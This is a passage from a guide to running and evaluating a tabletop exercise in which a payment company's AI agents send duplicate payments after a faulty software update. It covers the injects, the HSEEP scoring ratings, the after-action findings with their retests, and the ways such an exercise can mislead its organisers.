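| 2.40 p.m. | The software supplier, the bank and a company analyst disagree about the cause. | Does the stop depend on who is right? Duty payments manager | Orders the stop, or keeps it in place, and asks for records that would settle the matter | Waits for them to agree, or lifts the stop because one of them sounds certain |
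| Five minutes after the stop | The dashboard shows the agents' logins as disabled, but the bank is still receiving repeats. | How else can the company block them? Duty engineer | Blocks the agents at the gateway, then checks the bank's figures again | Trusts the dashboard |
| 3.30 p.m. | A second payment company tells the regulator that its agents are paying twice. | Warn other firms before anyone has confirmed the cause? Regulator's duty officer | Sends a short warning that explains what to check and what is still unknown | Waits for the supplier's report, or tells every firm to halt all its agents |
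| 5 p.m. | The supplier offers a corrected version. Wages for 9,000 delivery drivers are due at 6 p.m. | What should restart first? Head of operations | Pays the wages using agents that never had the update, and tries the new version on one agent | Installs the new version on all 500 at once |

The organisers need a contingency inject, which HSEEP defines as an extra event for when players don't take an expected action. If the helpline supervisor closes the baker's case, the bank's fraud team can ring at 2.25 to ask about the repeat payments. Evaluators still record that the company missed the complaint. A call from a journalist would also be realistic, because in the OTP case a news site questioned the bank after hearing from readers.

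In the 2.40 inject, each explanation for the duplicate payments should be believable. The supplier says its update, installed at 1.35, can't be to blame because the duplicates began 25 minutes later. It suspects the bank's confirmation messages. The bank says it has changed nothing. The analyst thinks customers' own AI agents may be asking for each payment twice. Banks would take that seriously because, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), they have trouble telling apart the agents that log in to customers' accounts.

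Players can test all three explanations if they ask for the right records. The request log shows only one request for each pair of payments, which rules out the customers' agents. The other 470 agents read the same confirmation messages without sending anything twice, so the bank is unlikely to be the cause. The agents start using an update when they restart, on the hour, so an update installed at 1.35 takes effect at 2 p.m. The timing therefore no longer counts in the supplier's favour.

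The company should stop the payments whoever is right about the cause, but the cause affects how many agents it should halt. If the bank's messages were at fault, agents that have worked correctly so far could start sending duplicate payments too. A manager who halts only the 30 agents should therefore have someone watch the rest for duplicates.

The second firm, which reports at 3.30, uses the same software supplier as the first but a different bank. The regulator learns this only by asking, and it is a clue because a fault that affects several firms often comes from something they share. In August 2025, customers of more than one Hungarian bank were charged again for earlier card purchases. The banks' trade association traced the fault to a card-accepting company outside the banking sector, according to 444's *Egy kártyaelfogadó technikai hibája miatt vonták le duplán a vásárlások árát*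 (2025). A good duty officer asks the supplier which other customers have the update and sends the warning without waiting for a reply.

The company, not the supplier, should decide whether to restart at 5 p.m. The Vanguard USA reports that the October guidance would have organisations resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This doesn't require the drivers to wait until the supplier has proved its repair, because 470 agents never had the update.

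### Scoring times and decisions

Evaluators need targets before the exercise starts, or they will be tempted to approve of whatever happens. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the American manual that the hospital's organisers also used, builds a target from a critical task, an impact (the amount the organisation must be able to handle) and a timeframe. For this company, one target could be to order all 30 updated agents to stop within 15 minutes of finding the repeats.

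HSEEP's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2013), a template for evaluators' score sheets, has four ratings. P means players met the objective without challenges. S means they met it but evaluators saw room for improvement. M means they met it with major challenges, such as disrupting other work, creating a safety risk or breaking a rule. U means they did not meet it.

Suppose the players take the 25, 40 and 10 minutes in the first row of the loss table. They halt all 500 agents because nobody knows which ones have the update.

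| Target | Result (illustrative) | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 minutes of the first complaint, find out whether others are affected | 10 minutes | P |
| Within 15 minutes of finding the repeats, order a stop covering all 30 updated agents | 40 minutes | U |
| Within 15 minutes of that order, block all payments by those agents | 10 minutes, but the stop halted 470 healthy agents for six hours | M |
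| Within an hour of the second firm's report, warn other firms that use the supplier | 25 minutes, but the warning did not explain how to check for repeats | S |

The score sheet should always give the minutes as well as the letter, because a stop after 16 minutes and no stop at all would both get a U. Evaluators should also judge a decision by what the players could have known. Halting everything at 3.05 was reasonable without a list of updated agents, so the M reflects the company's record-keeping rather than the duty manager's judgment.

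The score should not include participants' confidence. HSEEP uses feedback forms to collect participants' views, and organisers can learn from these that a briefing was confusing or a room too noisy. But the company's 40-minute delay in ordering a stop should count the same even if nine of the ten people present say they feel well prepared.

Afterwards, evaluators combine their notes into one timeline of who did what and when. The manual keeps this step separate from asking why, which helps because people tend to agree on times sooner than on reasons. In this run, the timeline shows that at 2.27 the duty manager wanted to stop the agents but thought she needed approval. She rang the head of operations, who joined at 2.58 after a meeting and agreed at 3.05.

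The evaluators then ask why at each step until they reach something the company can change. The manager waited because company policy reserves the decision for "senior management". It does so because the company wrote the policy when clerks sent payments in one daily batch and a stop could wait an hour. Training the duty manager to be more decisive would leave that policy in place for the next person on duty.

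### Three findings and their retests

The manual recommends that each observation state the issue, summarise the analysis and give the impact. Participants then meet to agree on repairs, owners and firm deadlines. HSEEP's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), a template for the written record, encourages users to add their own sections, and a column for the retest is worth adding. If the exercise took place on Tuesday 2 March 2027, the main findings might read as follows.

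| Finding and impact (illustrative) | Repair | Owner and deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duty manager could not order a stop without approval. The 40-minute wait allowed 4,800 duplicates, worth £408,000. | Give every duty payments manager written authority to stop any agent | Chief operating officer, 16 March | By 30 April, unannounced drills with two different managers. Each must order a stop within five minutes of seeing the evidence. |
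| Nobody could list the updated agents. The broad stop delayed 676,800 payments unnecessarily. | Keep a release record, and build a control that stops all agents on one version | Head of technology, 30 April | By 31 May, an evaluator picks a version at random. Staff must stop those agents in a test copy within five minutes while the rest keep working. |
| Disabling the logins did not stop the agents, because their access tokens were valid until 4 p.m. Without the block at the gateway, another 5,400 duplicates could have left, worth £459,000. | Make the stop cancel tokens as well, and cap repeats at 500 in any ten minutes | Head of payments, 31 May | By 30 June, a script sends duplicates through a test copy at twice the usual volume. The cap must hold, and a separate test of the stop must block all payments within two minutes. |

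Each owner has the power and budget to make the repair. "The technology team" would be a poor owner, because a regulator calling in May to check on progress would not know whom to ask for. The regulator should also record a finding against itself for its incomplete warning, with a named official and a date.

A finding stays open until the company passes the retest. A revised policy is not enough to close it, because the duty manager on a Sunday night may never have read the policy. If the company fails the retest, the owner sets a new date and explains what the repair missed.

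The retest should use a new story, because players will remember the answer to the original. For the first finding, the organisers could have agents send each payment only once, but to suppliers' old bank accounts. The cap on repeats would never trigger, so a manager would have to order the stop. The company would also see that its new cap covers only one kind of error.

If all the repairs work, the original fault would cost £42,500. If the cap fails but the company meets its other new targets, it would take 25 minutes to detect the fault, five to decide what to do and two to stop it. The company would lose £326,400, including £255,000 during detection, so it might look at detection next.

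### How this exercise could mislead

The easiest way to spoil the exercise is to reveal the cause. If the briefing describes "a faulty software update", or someone names the session Exercise Bad Update, players will go straight to the updated agents. If they then decide in ten minutes instead of 40, the loss comes to £459,000, £306,000 less than the same staff would probably lose in a real incident. A neutral title and a briefing that ends before 2 p.m. keep the cause hidden.

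A tabletop exercise can also make the stop look better than it is, because evaluators only hear players describe it, as *Developing Exercise Evaluation Guides* points out. The ten minutes in the score table partly depend on what the organisers' engineer said would happen. If the engineer had assumed that disabling a login works at once, the company would have recorded a perfect stop and not learned about the tokens. The after-action report should mark such times as estimates until a drill has measured them.

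Organisers can at least avoid assuming that every control works. The *Rolls & Responders Facilitator Manual*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, includes an inject in which the ready backups fail and players roll a die to find out how many hours the offsite ones will take. In this exercise, the facilitator could roll a die and multiply the result by five to get the number of minutes before the stop takes effect. The delay would average 17.5 minutes, and a six would add £204,000 to the loss compared with the ten-minute delay in the table.

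Conversations also go faster in an exercise than in a real incident. A player can say "I'd ring the bank" in two seconds, but the real call may involve a menu, a security check and ten minutes on hold. The organisers should have players make such calls to someone in another room, who answers after a realistic wait.

Finally, an average can understate the worst case. The £85 figure suits an ordinary Tuesday afternoon, but on payday the same agents might mostly be paying wages. Santander's duplicates averaged about £1,730 each, and at that value the 9,000 duplicates in this exercise would cost about £15.6 million. The company should also calculate the loss for its busiest day and then reconsider its cap, because 500 duplicates of that size would cost about £867,000, more than the whole loss in the original scenario.
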